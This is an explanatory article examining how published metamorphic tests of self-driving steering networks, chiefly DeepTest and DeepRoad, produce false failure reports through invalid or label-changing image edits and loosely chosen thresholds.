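# False failure reports from invalid inputs in published tests of deep neural networks

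## How driving networks are tested with altered images, and when a failure report is false

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some of these networks steer cars by taking an image from a camera and returning a steering angle. To look for faults with little effort, researchers take a frame from a recorded drive, alter it (add fog, tilt it, cover the road with snow) and run the network on both versions. They report a failure if the steering angle changes too much. Published tests of this kind have reported thousands of failures, some of them false. The altered image may show a scene that no camera could record or that no driver could make sense of, or it may show a reasonable scene that requires different steering from the original. In these cases the test still reports a failure, although the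 network may have done nothing wrong.

### The steering task

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at NVIDIA to turn the raw pixels of one front-facing camera directly into steering commands. The only training signal was the human driver's steering angle. Although they never trained the network to detect the outline of the road, it learned to detect useful road features, presumably because those features helped it match the driver.

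The online school Udacity made a public contest of the same task. As Udacity (2017) tells it, the company announced an open-source self-driving car in September 2016 and then set a series of challenges, an early one being to predict steering angles with deep learning. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, describe the data. Cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while the car logged the driver's steering. That gave 101,397 frames for training and 5,615 for the test. The five training videos add up to only about 28 minutes of driving. Entries competed on root mean square error,

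$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the driver's angle for frame $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's. A low error means that the network steers much as that driver did, on those roads and in that weather. The weather was sunny, so a low error is no evidence about fog or snow. Filming and labelling new drives in bad weather costs a lot, which is the main attraction of altering the frames one already has.

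### Testing without an answer key

Testers treat the driver's recorded steering angle as the correct answer for a frame in the dataset, but an altered frame has no recorded angle because nobody drove through the altered scene. Software engineers call whatever decides between pass and fail a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), says the problem is particularly bad in machine learning because people build these systems to answer questions that nobody has answered before. The survey defines a bug as an imperfection that makes a system's behaviour differ from the required behaviour, so a failure report is only as reliable as the requirement behind it. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in their paper on the testing tool DeepTest that writing a full requirement for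 steering would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

The usual workaround is metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998 in *Metamorphic Testing* (reissued in 2020). The tester starts from a test that the program has apparently passed, changes the input in a known way and checks how the output changes. The rule that connects the two runs is called a metamorphic relation, and the tester can check it without knowing the correct output for the new input.

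Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepRoad*, a 2018 paper on a tool of the same name, illustrate this with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of some awkward number, but does know that $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ and that $\sin(x + 2\pi) = \sin(x)$. One known case, $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, therefore yields two more: the program must return −1 for $-\pi/2$ and 1 for $5\pi/2$. In general form the relation is

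$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

where $p$ is the program, $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ is the change that should follow in the output.

In the driving version, $f_I$ is a transformation $t$ of the image, such as new weather, and $f_O$ leaves the angle as it was:

$$DNN(t(i)) = DNN(i)$$

A network cannot be expected to give exactly the same output for an image $i$ and its altered version $t(i)$, so the tester sets a tolerance $\epsilon$ and reports a failure when $|DNN(i) - DNN(t(i))| > \epsilon$.

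The sine identities are theorems, so a program that breaks one by more than rounding error has a bug. The driving relation, however, is an assumption about roads and weather. When a network breaks it, either the network is at fault or the assumption is false for that image, and comparing the outputs is not enough to tell which. *MarMot* (2023), a paper on monitoring driving systems while they run, says only that a violation "might indicate" that a network is operating unreliably.

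The general form also allows the output to change. If a tester mirrors a frame left to right, the expected angle should change sign, just as $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. But DeepTest and DeepRoad build on the rule that the angle should stay the same, and that rule remains in use. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) has a relation in which the weather changes to snow, the lane's direction and angle stay the same, and the output should stay within an error margin.

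### One image, from seed to report

DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues presented in 2018, makes test images with fixed operations such as shifts, rotations, blurring and overlays of fog or rain. DeepRoad, from later that year, uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained on real footage of snow and rain to redraw sunny frames in that weather. Both tools test driving networks from the Udacity challenge.

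Suppose the tool picks a sunny frame in which a two-lane road bends gently to the left (the seed image) and adds fog to a copy of it (the test image). The network predicts a steering angle of 5° left for the seed image and 3° right for the test image. The predictions differ by 8°, which exceeds the 5° tolerance, so the tool counts a failure without anyone having to look at the images.

DeepTest compares the prediction for the altered image with the angle that the human driver chose on the seed, whereas DeepRoad compares the network's two predictions with each other. This difference matters if the network is already wrong on the seed. If it had returned 6° right for both images, DeepRoad's rule would pass the test even though the car would run off the outside of a left-hand bend. This is a false pass, meaning that the test passes although the output is wrong. DeepTest's rule could catch this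 error because the driver steered left. But both rules apply the seed's answer to the altered image, and both go wrong when that answer no longer fits.

Tian and colleagues note that an image usually has no single correct steering angle, since a car can safely tolerate small variations. A test with a tight tolerance therefore reports many false failures, but loosening the tolerance makes the test miss real ones.

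DeepTest's search for test images also relies on neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold. The search keeps altered images that raise this share, on the theory that they test parts of the network that earlier images did not activate.

### Four questions about a reported failure

A logged failure doesn't show whether the scene could occur, whether a human could say what to do in it, whether the right action is still the one for the seed image, or whether the network's output was actually unsafe. An image can fail one of these checks and pass the others, so it helps to have an example of each kind of failure.

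DeepTest's fog images show scenes that could not occur. In the DeepRoad paper, Zhang and colleagues object that the fog looks like a dimmed photograph with a smoke effect mixed in, whereas the density of real fog varies with depth. An image is realistic if a real camera could plausibly have recorded it. These images are not realistic, although a driver who saw one would still know which way to steer.

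An image can also be realistic without being a valid input. If a test brightens a frame enough, the road disappears into white. Real cameras do record such frames when the sun is low. Du and colleagues mention a sensor fully saturated by the sun, and suggest that a network would do better to use the frames just before it. A driver shown only the white frame could not give a steering angle. On the road, the driver would probably slow down, but the Udacity networks have no output for slowing down.

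The word "valid" here follows Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They call an input valid if "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". They wrote this definition for image classifiers and studied only those. When it is applied to steering, the label becomes a narrow range of angles, since two good drivers will not hold the wheel identically. Riccio and Tonella also distinguish validity from realism. A digitally altered picture of a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable to anyone as an animal.

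Shifting every pixel of a frame to one side changes the correct steering angle, because the car now appears off-centre in its lane. Du and colleagues used such shifts to make extra training images, and added an offset to the steering angle to match each new position. If a tester shifts the frame but keeps the old angle as the expected output, the test logs a false failure when the network correctly steers back towards the centre and its angle differs from the old one by more than the tolerance. It logs a false pass if the network holds the old angle and stays off-centre. A transformation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, so this shift is not label-preserving, even though the image is still readable. Riccio and Tonella reserve the term "true misclassification" for errors on valid images that have kept their original label.

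A failure report can also be false because of a harmless deviation, which is an output on an acceptable image that breaks the pass/fail rule but would still be safe. For example, on a wide, empty, straight road, a slightly darker image might change the steering angle by 3° for a single frame when the tolerance is 2°. The scene is ordinary, the right action is unchanged, and the car stays comfortably in its lane. Tian and colleagues themselves found cases in which DeepTest had reported an error but the model's output was safe.

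A false failure report, by contrast, is a reported failure that does not show a fault, because the input was invalid or unrealistic or because the expected output was wrong. It needs a different remedy from a harmless deviation. A wider tolerance stops harmless deviations from being reported as failures, but it does not make a white frame readable, and it hides a wrong expected angle only when the error is small.

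The word "unrealistic" is the most debatable part of this definition. A network that swerves on badly drawn fog, where any driver would have stayed in the lane, has shown some kind of weakness, and a tester could reasonably want to know about it. Riccio and Tonella point out that tools that alter images pixel by pixel produce images more like an attacker's work than anything a camera records in the field, so these images are more relevant to security testing than to testing whether a system does its ordinary job. The same reasoning suggests that whether to count a failure in fog or rain depends on what the count is meant to measure. The failure is good evidence that the network is sensitive to changes in pixels, but weak evidence of how the car would behave in fog, because the altered image does not resemble real fog. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about earlier driving tests,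 where artefacts in the images make it hard to tell a flaw in the network from a flaw in the testing technique.

### A network returns an angle for any image

Ordinary software offers some protection against bad tests. A square-root function should raise an error when a tester passes it a negative number, so the tester learns at once that the test was at fault. Neural networks have no such check. As Riccio and Tonella explain, they accept any array of numbers with the right dimensions. A classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car. A steering network will return an angle for a correctly resized photograph of a kitchen, and the comparison step will treat that angle like any other prediction.

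So the screening has to come from outside the network, either from people or from a validator, a program that classifies test images as valid or invalid. Validators usually compare an image with the network's training data. An image that resembles this data is in-distribution, and one that does not is out of distribution. This property is easy to confuse with validity. Zhang and colleagues define validity this way in DeepRoad, where an input is valid if it lies close enough to the training images. For a network trained only on sunny roads, that rule is meant to reject a genuine photograph of a snowy road, even one that any driver could steer by.

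This is sensible for their purpose, since they want a car that can recognise unfamiliar conditions while driving and advise the driver to take over. But it would be a mistake to sort failure reports this way. If a network steers off a real snowy road that a human could follow, the failure is genuine, even if it happened because the training data contained no snow. An invalid image can also pass as similar to the training data. Riccio and Tonella found pictures in tests of image classifiers that validators accepted as similar to the training data but that people saw as incoherent patchworks.

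Some later driving tests include a validity check. In the experiments of *AutoMT* (2025), which derives its metamorphic relations from traffic rules, an altered case counts as invalid if it fails any of three yes-or-no checks.

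## How altering an image can change the correct steering or produce an impossible scene

DeepTest can alter a frame in nine ways, which Tian and colleagues sort into three groups. Brightness and contrast change the value of each pixel. Translation, scaling, shear and rotation are affine transformations, which move the pixels but keep straight lines straight. Blur, fog and rain mix each pixel with its neighbours. Tian and colleagues argue that steering should not change much under different lighting or weather, under blur, or under "any affine transformations with small parameter values", so they keep the seed image's steering angle as the expected answer. They do not give a numerical limit for "small".

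They used wide ranges. In one experiment, they applied seven of the nine transformations (all except fog and rain) to 1,000 frames at ten strengths each, producing 70,000 images. A second set of images came from an automated search with its own ranges, which are in the released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*. In the table, $p$ is a pixel's value and $(x, y)$ is its position, counted from the top left corner.

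| Transformation | Formula | Range in single edits | Range in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $p' = p + \beta$ | 10 to 100 | −21 to 20 |
| Contrast | $p' = \alpha p$ | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Translation | $x' = x + t,\; y' = y + t$ | 10 to 100 pixels | −50 to 49 pixels |
| Scaling | $x' = sx,\; y' = sy$ | 1.5 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Shear | $x' = x + sy,\; y' = y$ | −1.0 to −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
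| Rotation | turn about the centre | 3° to 30° | −30° to 29° |
| Blur | average over neighbours | ten filters, up to 9 pixels across | much the same |

The published totals exclude some of the harsher single edits. Before counting failures, Tian and colleagues drop any setting that moves a network's average error too far from its error on the seed images. They do not apply this filter to the images from the search.

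### Brightness, contrast and blur

The strongest contrast edits can erase a lane line that a driver needs to see. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and higher results are capped at 255. Suppose the asphalt in a sunny frame has a value of 120 and the painted lane line a value of 200. With a contrast factor of 1.2, they become 144 and 240, and the line is as easy to see as before. With a factor of 3, both reach 255 and the line disappears. A driver might still steer by the verge or the trees, so the frame isn't necessarily invalid, but the steering angle is harder to judge than on the seed image.

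Raising the brightness by 100 distorts the image less, turning the same two values into 220 and 255 and leaving the line visible. However, the released code may not always do this. The single-edit scripts for two of the tested networks add $\beta$ to the colour image in one call to OpenCV, an image-processing library. In OpenCV's Python interface, a plain number normally changes only the first colour channel, which is blue in these files. If that happened here, the frames turned bluish instead of brighter. The search scripts avoid the problem by splitting each frame into its three channels and adding $\beta$ to each.

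Blur is the alteration least likely to make a test input invalid. The Udacity frames measure 640 by 480 pixels, and the widest blur filter averages over a patch 9 pixels across. The networks also shrink every frame, in one case to 128 by 128, which discards much of the fine detail that blur removes. The road is still visible and the original steering angle is still correct, so a network whose steering changes sharply on a blurred frame probably has a real weakness.

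### Scaling, rotation and black edges

DeepTest evaluated Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the models that came second, third and sixth in the Udacity challenge. The effect of an affine edit depends partly on how each model prepares its input, and this is clearest with scaling.

ARiSE-Lab's code scales a frame by enlarging the whole picture to 3,840 by 2,880 pixels, six times its original width and height. The network's own preparation step then shrinks it again. For Chauffeur, the two steps nearly cancel out, so the network receives almost the same picture as before. Rambo's prediction code also resizes the whole frame. Scaling looks like the most destructive edit in the table if you assume that the enlarged picture is cropped to the original frame size, which would leave only 1/36 of it, or about 3%, in view.

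Epoch's preprocessing first cuts off the top 200 rows of each frame, which normally removes a large part of the scene above the road. In a frame enlarged by a factor of six, those 200 rows correspond to only 33 rows of the original, so most of what is normally removed stays in and the road is squashed into the lower part of the image. The correct steering hasn't changed, but the image doesn't resemble a closer view of the road, and the test instead measures how Epoch handles unusual framing.

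The published results fit this reading of the code. Tian and colleagues report that scaling raised Epoch's median neuron coverage per seed image by 93%, compared with less than 1% for the part of Chauffeur that processes single frames. Epoch is also the only one of the three models that had scaling failures in their main results.

Rotation mimics a camera that leans to one side. A 3° lean could come from a sloping road or a loose mount, but a 30° lean would mean the car was close to tipping over. In principle the steering angle stays correct in both cases, since tilting the camera does not move the car. But a driver recognises a tilted picture largely by its horizon, and Chauffeur keeps only the lower half of each frame. Without a horizon, a tilted lane can look like a lane that runs off to one side. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that for a frame rotated by 30°, the top of the range, it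 is hard to define the correct output automatically without knowing what the picture contains.

Translation, shear and rotation also leave part of the frame empty. The code does not set a fill colour, so OpenCV fills the empty area with its default, black. After a shift of 100 pixels, a black band runs down the left side and along the top. Chauffeur and Epoch both crop away the top band, but the left one stays in view. The strongest shear slides the bottom row 480 pixels to the left, leaving three quarters of that row black. No working camera records a black wedge where the road should be, and a network may well respond to the edge of the wedge as if it were the edge of the road.

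In the DeepRoad paper, Zhang and colleagues object to affine edits in general, arguing that car cameras rarely record anything like them. Their objection is fair for large edits but too broad for small ones. Cars constantly lean, pitch and turn by a degree or two, and each movement changes the picture roughly as a small rotation or shift does.

### A shifted frame with the old steering angle

Translation has a different problem. The shifted scene can be perfectly possible while the expected answer is wrong.

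When a car is in the middle of a straight lane, the driver holds the wheel at 0°. If DeepTest shifts the camera's picture 50 pixels to the right (and 50 down, because it always shifts both ways by the same amount), the lane appears further to the right. Assuming for this example that the lens covers 60° from side to side, 50 pixels near the middle of the frame correspond to about 5°, so the shifted picture is close to what the camera would record if the car pointed 5° to the left of the road. At 72 km/h, that car would move 1.8 metres sideways every second, so it would have to steer right.

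Suppose a good driver would steer 7° right, and the tolerance is 5°. The tool reports a failure for a network that returns 7° right, because that breaks the rule, but passes one that returns 0°, even though its car would start to cross the lane line within a second. A tester who compared the two networks by their failures on shifted frames would therefore rate the one that corrects its course as worse.

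A shift of 10 pixels would make the car seem to point only about 1° off. The right correction would probably fall within the tolerance, and both networks would pass. The condition that affine changes must be small is therefore sound, but the range of shifts goes up to 100 pixels. A 50-pixel shift, in the middle of that range, got through the filter based on average error. When Tian and colleagues checked reported failures by eye, they judged Epoch's output on a frame shifted by (50, 50) to be safe and used it as one of their illustrations of false positives.

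Strictly speaking, moving every pixel by the same amount imitates a car that has turned, more than a car that has drifted off the lane centre. When a camera moves sideways, the near part of the road slides across the picture further than the distant part. If the road is flat, the camera is at height $h$ and it moves sideways by a distance $d$, then a point on the road that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon slides by

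$$\Delta x = \frac{d}{h}\, y$$

pixels, and points on the horizon stay where they are. This is a shear. With a camera 1.3 metres above the road, DeepTest's weakest shear (−0.1) imitates a car that has drifted 13 centimetres to the right, and its strongest (−1.0) a car that has drifted 1.3 metres. Both also add some apparent turning, because the code holds the top row of the picture still and not the horizon. Whichever edit the tester uses, the lane has moved relative to the car, and beyond small values the old angle no longer fits.

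NVIDIA's engineers used edits of this kind for training, and they changed the steering commands to match. Bojarski and colleagues explain that a network trained only on normal human driving never learns to recover from its mistakes, so the car slowly drifts off the road. They therefore mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras gave real views from two off-centre positions, and the team produced other shifts and rotations by transforming the view from the nearest camera. For each of these images, they replaced the driver's steering command with one that would return the car to the desired position and direction within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the same project, also describes pairing shifted images with commands that guide the car back to the lane centre.

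A network that learned this lesson well would break DeepTest's rule on a large enough shift, because the rule forbids the behaviour it learned. The conflict could also do damage after the test, because Tian and colleagues suggest repairing a network by adding the images it failed on to its training data. Doing this with shifted frames and the old angles would train the network to ignore that it is off course. Tian and colleagues tried retraining only with fog and rain, where the problem doesn't arise.

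NVIDIA's images had flaws too, because an exact change of viewpoint requires knowing the distance to everything in the scene, which Bojarski and colleagues did not. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, and larger shifts distort them more. The team considered the distortions harmless for training. They chose the size of each shift at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers, so most of the altered frames showed positions not far outside ordinary driving.

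The same team also tested with altered images in a way that avoids the false pass. Their simulator redrew each frame of recorded video as it would have looked if the network had been steering, and the network's steering output then determined the next frame. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. Nobody has to decide in advance the right angle for a shifted frame, because a network that ignores a shift stays off course, and the simulator counts an intervention if the error grows past a metre.

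### Fog and rain from Photoshop

When fog or rain is added to an image, the expected steering angle is still reasonable, because a bend needs roughly the same angle in rain as in sunshine as long as the driver can see the road. However, the altered image may not look like real fog or rain.

Tian and colleagues made both effects by combining filters from Adobe Photoshop. They cite two tutorials for photographers, one on adding "dramatic rain" to a photo and one on mist for atmospheric landscapes. The paper gives no range of strengths for either effect, so readers cannot check them against a limit as they can a shift measured in pixels.

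Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A standard approximation for the light that reaches the camera from an object at distance $d$ is

$$I = J e^{-kd} + A\,(1 - e^{-kd})$$

where $J$ is the object's own brightness, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $k$ is the fog's density. With $k = 0.03$ per metre, 74% of an object's light gets through from 10 metres away but only 5% from 100 metres. A driver in such fog can follow the lane lines just ahead and cannot see the next bend. A haze of equal strength over the whole picture gets both wrong. It can blot out the nearby lines that a driver would still have, and it leaves a distant bend more visible than it should be.

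Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint about DeepTest's rain. DeepTest draws it as lines over a sharp, dry photograph, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the picture. A network could pass the drawn version and fail when drops collect in front of the lens, so the test can miss real failures as well as report false ones.

Zhang and colleagues were presenting a competing tool, and they based their criticism on looking at sample images. They did not measure how many of DeepTest's fog and rain failures would disappear with better pictures. Still, Tian and colleagues concede part of the point, writing that the generated pictures may not be exactly reproducible in reality because of factors like the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops. They expect image processing to narrow the gap. Their defence is reasonable for a first tool, but the failures counted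 under "fog" and "rain" occurred on images made with two Photoshop effects.

### Networks that use several frames

The discussion so far has treated each frame separately, but only Epoch processes frames that way. Rambo takes as input the differences between three consecutive frames. Chauffeur steers using features from the last 100 frames. Autumn, one of the networks that DeepRoad tests, first computes optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. For these three networks, an altered image is part of a sequence, which can be impossible even when every frame in it looks plausible.

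Rambo shows how much depends on treating the frames alike. If a tester adds the same brightness to two consecutive frames $I_1$ and $I_2$, the edit drops out of the difference:

$$(I_2 + \beta) - (I_1 + \beta) = I_2 - I_1$$

except where pixels hit the limit of 255. If the amount changes from one frame to the next, the difference contains the edit as well as the movement of the car.

DeepTest's search changes the strength of an edit from one frame to the next. ARiSE-Lab's script for Rambo applies the same kinds of edit to all three frames but takes neighbouring values from the list of strengths, and a comment in the code describes the parameters as "slightly different". Translation changes by one pixel per frame, which hardly matters. Shear changes by 0.1, which moves the bottom row of a 480-row picture 48 pixels sideways between frames. Contrast also changes by 0.1, so three successive frames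 can have factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The whole picture then doubles in brightness after the first frame, and the difference image shows the scenery as well as whatever moved.

Rambo may plausibly respond to such a jump as if it were motion and steer accordingly, in which case the failure report would reflect a movement that no car made. Neither the DeepTest results nor the code tests this hypothesis. Rambo produced about four fifths of the failures from the search, which fits, but a more fragile network would produce the same pattern. It would be easy to test the hypothesis by running Rambo on the same edits twice, once with equal strengths across the three frames and once with unequal ones, and comparing the outputs.

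The single-edit scripts handle Chauffeur more carefully, applying one fixed edit to 100 earlier frames before recording any result so that its memory contains no sudden jump. A car that really pointed 5° to the left for 100 frames would leave the road, but the car in the altered film continues along the lane, as it did in the original recording. A camera mounted at an angle explains the film better, and in that case the original steering angle is still correct. The argument about false passes is therefore strongest for Epoch, which uses a single frame and cannot distinguish an angled camera from a car pointing the wrong way, and weaker for a network with memory.

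The same concern, also a hypothesis, applies to DeepRoad's generated weather. DeepRoad describes a method that redraws the images one at a time. If the snow on the road has a slightly different texture in each frame, Autumn's optical flow could register the changes as movement.

### A search that rewards coverage

DeepTest's search combines edits automatically, so distortions can build up. Tian and colleagues started the search from 100 seed images for each network.

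1. Take the newest image on the pile, which at first is the seed image.
2. Pick two transformations, with a preference for ones that have recently worked, and give each a random strength.
3. Run the network on the result. If at least one neuron goes above the threshold for the first time in the whole search, save the new image and put it on top of the pile.
4. If ten attempts bring no new neuron, remove the image from the pile and go back to the one below it.

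An image that succeeds becomes the starting point for the next pair of edits. The ranges in the table limit each edit but not their combined effect. A rotation of 20° in one round and 25° in the next leaves the road tilted by 45°. Two rounds with a contrast factor of 0.1 leave 1% of the original brightness, so a pure white lane line falls from a pixel value of 255 to about 3 and the picture looks black to a human. A rotation also leaves black corners, and later edits move these further into the frame because nothing restores the lost parts of the scene.

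The expected answer stays the same throughout. The script for Epoch records the network's prediction next to the human driver's angle for the original seed image, even after many rounds of editing.

It is harder to tell how many edits each image accumulated in practice. The search produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo, whose script saves three frames for every test. Chauffeur and Epoch average between two and three images per seed image, so most chains of edits must have been short. But the search counts each neuron only once, which makes new neurons easiest to find at the beginning, so the first few seed images may have gone through many more rounds than the rest. In what looks like a mistake, the released script for Chauffeur also returns to the unedited image before applying the second transformation, so only one edit per round survives. If the published results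 came from this version, Chauffeur's images were less altered than the paper's description suggests.

Tian and colleagues limited their search to transformations they considered realistic. They write that inputs chosen only to raise coverage may not be very useful if they are unlikely to occur in the real world, even when they expose faulty behaviour. But they judged realism only when choosing the transformations. The search itself checks only coverage, so an implausible image that activates a new neuron counts as much as an ordinary one.

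The scripts do discard some images because the program cannot process them. Epoch's preparation step again cuts off the top 200 rows. If the search has halved the size of a frame, leaving 240 rows, the network receives the bottom 40, which show only the lowest sixth of the scene. If that image raises coverage, the search keeps it. If a later round halves the frame again, the cut removes all 120 remaining rows, and the script should stop with an error and move on to another image.

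## How DeepTest counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours

DeepTest reports an erroneous behaviour each time a network's steering angle on an altered image differs too much from the human driver's angle on the seed image. Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 of these across the networks Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Their abstract reports "thousands of erroneous behaviors" under realistic driving conditions, many of them potentially fatal, and Tian's doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (2021), repeats the claim. The total depends on two thresholds that the team chose, and about two thirds of it comes from a single network in artificial fog.

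### The pass/fail rule

Tian and colleagues wanted a tolerance that would let small, safe variations pass, and they took it from the network's own mistakes. Even on unaltered frames, a network never matches the driver exactly. The tolerance depends on the network's mean squared error on the original images, $\text{MSE}_{orig}$, which is the RMSE before the square root. If $y_i$ is the driver's angle on seed image $i$, an altered version of that image passes if the network's new angle $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ satisfies

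$$(y_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,t})^2 \le \lambda \,\text{MSE}_{orig}$$

where $\lambda$ is a multiplier that the tester sets. The published total uses $\lambda = 5$. Since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, the network may stray from the driver by a little over twice its typical (root mean square) error.

This rule uses the network's prediction for the seed image only in computing the average. Suppose the driver steered 5° left, the network predicts 1° left on the seed image, and the tolerance is 3.4°. The network is already 4° off, so any edit that doesn't change its prediction produces a failure report. With seven kinds of edit at ten strengths each, that one mistake could produce up to 70 reports. The network does disagree with the driver, but the edits didn't cause the disagreement.

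Fewer than one in five unaltered frames can have a squared error more than five times the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the share is about 2.5%, and at $\lambda = 1$ it would be about 32%. Tian and colleagues don't report how many unaltered frames break the same rule, which would be the natural baseline for DeepTest's total.

### A tolerance of 3 degrees or 14

To express the tolerance in degrees, one needs the networks' errors. Tian and colleagues list an "MSE" of 0.06 for Chauffeur, on a scale where they divide each angle by 25 because the car's maximum steering angle is 25°. If 0.06 is a mean square, as the label says, the tolerance at $\lambda = 5$ is

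$$25\sqrt{5 \times 0.06} \approx 13.7^\circ$$

which is more than half of the full steering range to one side. But if 0.06 is a root mean square, the mean square is only $0.06^2 = 0.0036$, and the tolerance is

$$25\sqrt{5 \times 0.0036} \approx 3.4^\circ$$

The 0.06 is almost certainly a root mean square error. Udacity ranked the entries by that measure, and Du and colleagues compared their own results with the final leaderboard, where a score of 0.0709 would have come fourth and 0.1123 tenth. The previously reported scores in DeepTest's paper fit that scale, with 0.06 for Rambo and Chauffeur (second and third) and 0.08 for Epoch (sixth). Du and colleagues also found that always predicting an angle of zero gives a root mean square error of 0.2076, which is a mean squared error of about 0.043. If Chauffeur's 0.06 were a mean squared error, the third-place entry would have done worse than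 always predicting zero.

The mix-up seems to have come from ARiSE-Lab's code. The scripts that check each network's accuracy call a function named `calc_rmse`, which takes a square root in its last line, and then print the result with the label "mse".

It is still unclear which tolerance Tian and colleagues used in the count. For Chauffeur, it was about 3.4° if they computed a true mean square for the rule, or 13.7° if they put the printed 0.06 straight into the formula. The repository's README names a `metamorphictesting` folder, which presumably held this step, but the folder is missing from the released files.

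| Network | Place in the challenge | Error measured by Tian and colleagues | Tolerance with a true mean square | Tolerance with the printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 2nd | 0.05 | 2.8° | 12.5° |
| Chauffeur | 3rd | 0.06 | 3.4° | 13.7° |
| Epoch | 6th | 0.10 | 5.6° | 17.7° |

On either calculation, the least accurate network has the widest tolerance. With a true mean square, a 4° deviation counts as a failure for Rambo and Chauffeur but not for Epoch, so the number of reports does not reliably show which network is safest.

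The degrees are also uncertain. The script that extracts frames from the recording saves the logged steering-wheel angle without dividing it by 25. The log comes from ROS, a robotics framework that measures angles in radians by convention. If the logged angles are in radians, Chauffeur's 3.4° corresponds to turning the steering wheel 7.7°, which in a typical car turns the front wheels by about half a degree. The degrees below follow the paper's scale.

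### A filter that relies on the network under test

Because the seed's angle doesn't fit every altered image, Tian and colleagues added a second threshold to remove unsuitable edits. Each kind of edit at each strength is one setting, such as a rotation of 9°. For every setting they computed the network's mean squared error on the altered images, still measured against the driver's angles on the seeds, and kept the setting only if

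$$|\text{MSE}_{(trans,\,param)} - \text{MSE}_{org}| \le \epsilon$$

The published total uses $\epsilon = 0.03$.

The formula is meant to keep only label-preserving transformations. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the road and the camera, but the formula measures only the network's output. It keeps a setting if the network's outputs stay close to the original angles on average.

If a network always steers straight ahead, its average error is the same before and after every edit, so the filter keeps them all, including a 100-pixel shift that calls for a different angle. A good network would correct for the shift and move away from the old angles, which would raise its average error and might cause the filter to discard the setting. The filter is therefore most likely to keep shifted frames when the network does not respond to them, which is when they produce false passes.

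The filter can also discard real failures. Suppose a mild blur leaves the road visible but makes a network's steering angle wrong by 10°, a squared error of $(10/25)^2 = 0.16$. If this happens on 1% of frames, the average error rises by 0.0016 and the failures are counted. If it happens on every frame, the average rises by 0.16 and the filter removes that blur setting, so none of the failures are counted. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the filter removes the setting once the network fails this badly on about 19% of frames. If Tian and colleagues instead applied $\epsilon$ to the printed root mean square figures, the filter removes it at about 3% of frames for Chauffeur.

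The filter makes the zeros in the results hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues observe that some networks are more prone to certain errors than others, citing Rambo's 23 failures on sheared images when the other two networks have none. But a zero can mean either that the network passed every sheared image or that the filter removed every strength of shear. The paper doesn't list which settings the filter kept.

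DeepTest did not apply the filter to fog, rain or the automated search. Tian and colleagues reason that fog and rain should not change the steering angle, and that the search has no single setting to remove because it combines several edits. These three groups make up 6,009 of the 6,339 reports, or 95%.

The filter might have excluded some of them. In a separate retraining experiment, Tian and colleagues report that Epoch's error was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones. The difference of 0.08 is larger than any $\epsilon$ they tried. However, if these errors are also root mean squares, the mean squares are about 0.010 and 0.032, and the difference of 0.022 is small enough for the filter to keep the foggy images.

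### How the thresholds change the total

Tian and colleagues published their counts for ten values of $\lambda$ and five of $\epsilon$, so readers can see how much the choice of values affects the count. The table below uses $\epsilon = 0.03$ and Chauffeur's tolerance, calculated with a true mean square.

| $\lambda$ | Tolerance | Single edits | Fog | Rain | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
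| 1 | 1.5° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 2.1° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 3.4° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 4.0° | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 4.7° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The same images and networks could have given a headline count of nearly 40,000 or about 3,500 under other settings. Tian and colleagues don't explain why they chose $\lambda = 5$ or $\epsilon = 0.03$. Their phrase "thousands of erroneous behaviors" holds for every row, but the mix of reports changes. As $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 10, the share from single edits falls from 59% to almost none, while the share from fog rises from 23% to 81%.

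The choice of $\epsilon$ affects only the single edits. At $\lambda = 5$, single edits give 95 reports with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 641 with $\epsilon = 0.05$. One entry in the published table must be wrong, because for $\epsilon = 0.05$ the count rises from 3,376 at $\lambda = 3$ to 4,884 at $\lambda = 4$. A higher $\lambda$ loosens the tolerance, so it cannot produce more failures. The fog count at $\lambda = 4$ is also 4,884, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The headline total doesn't use that entry.

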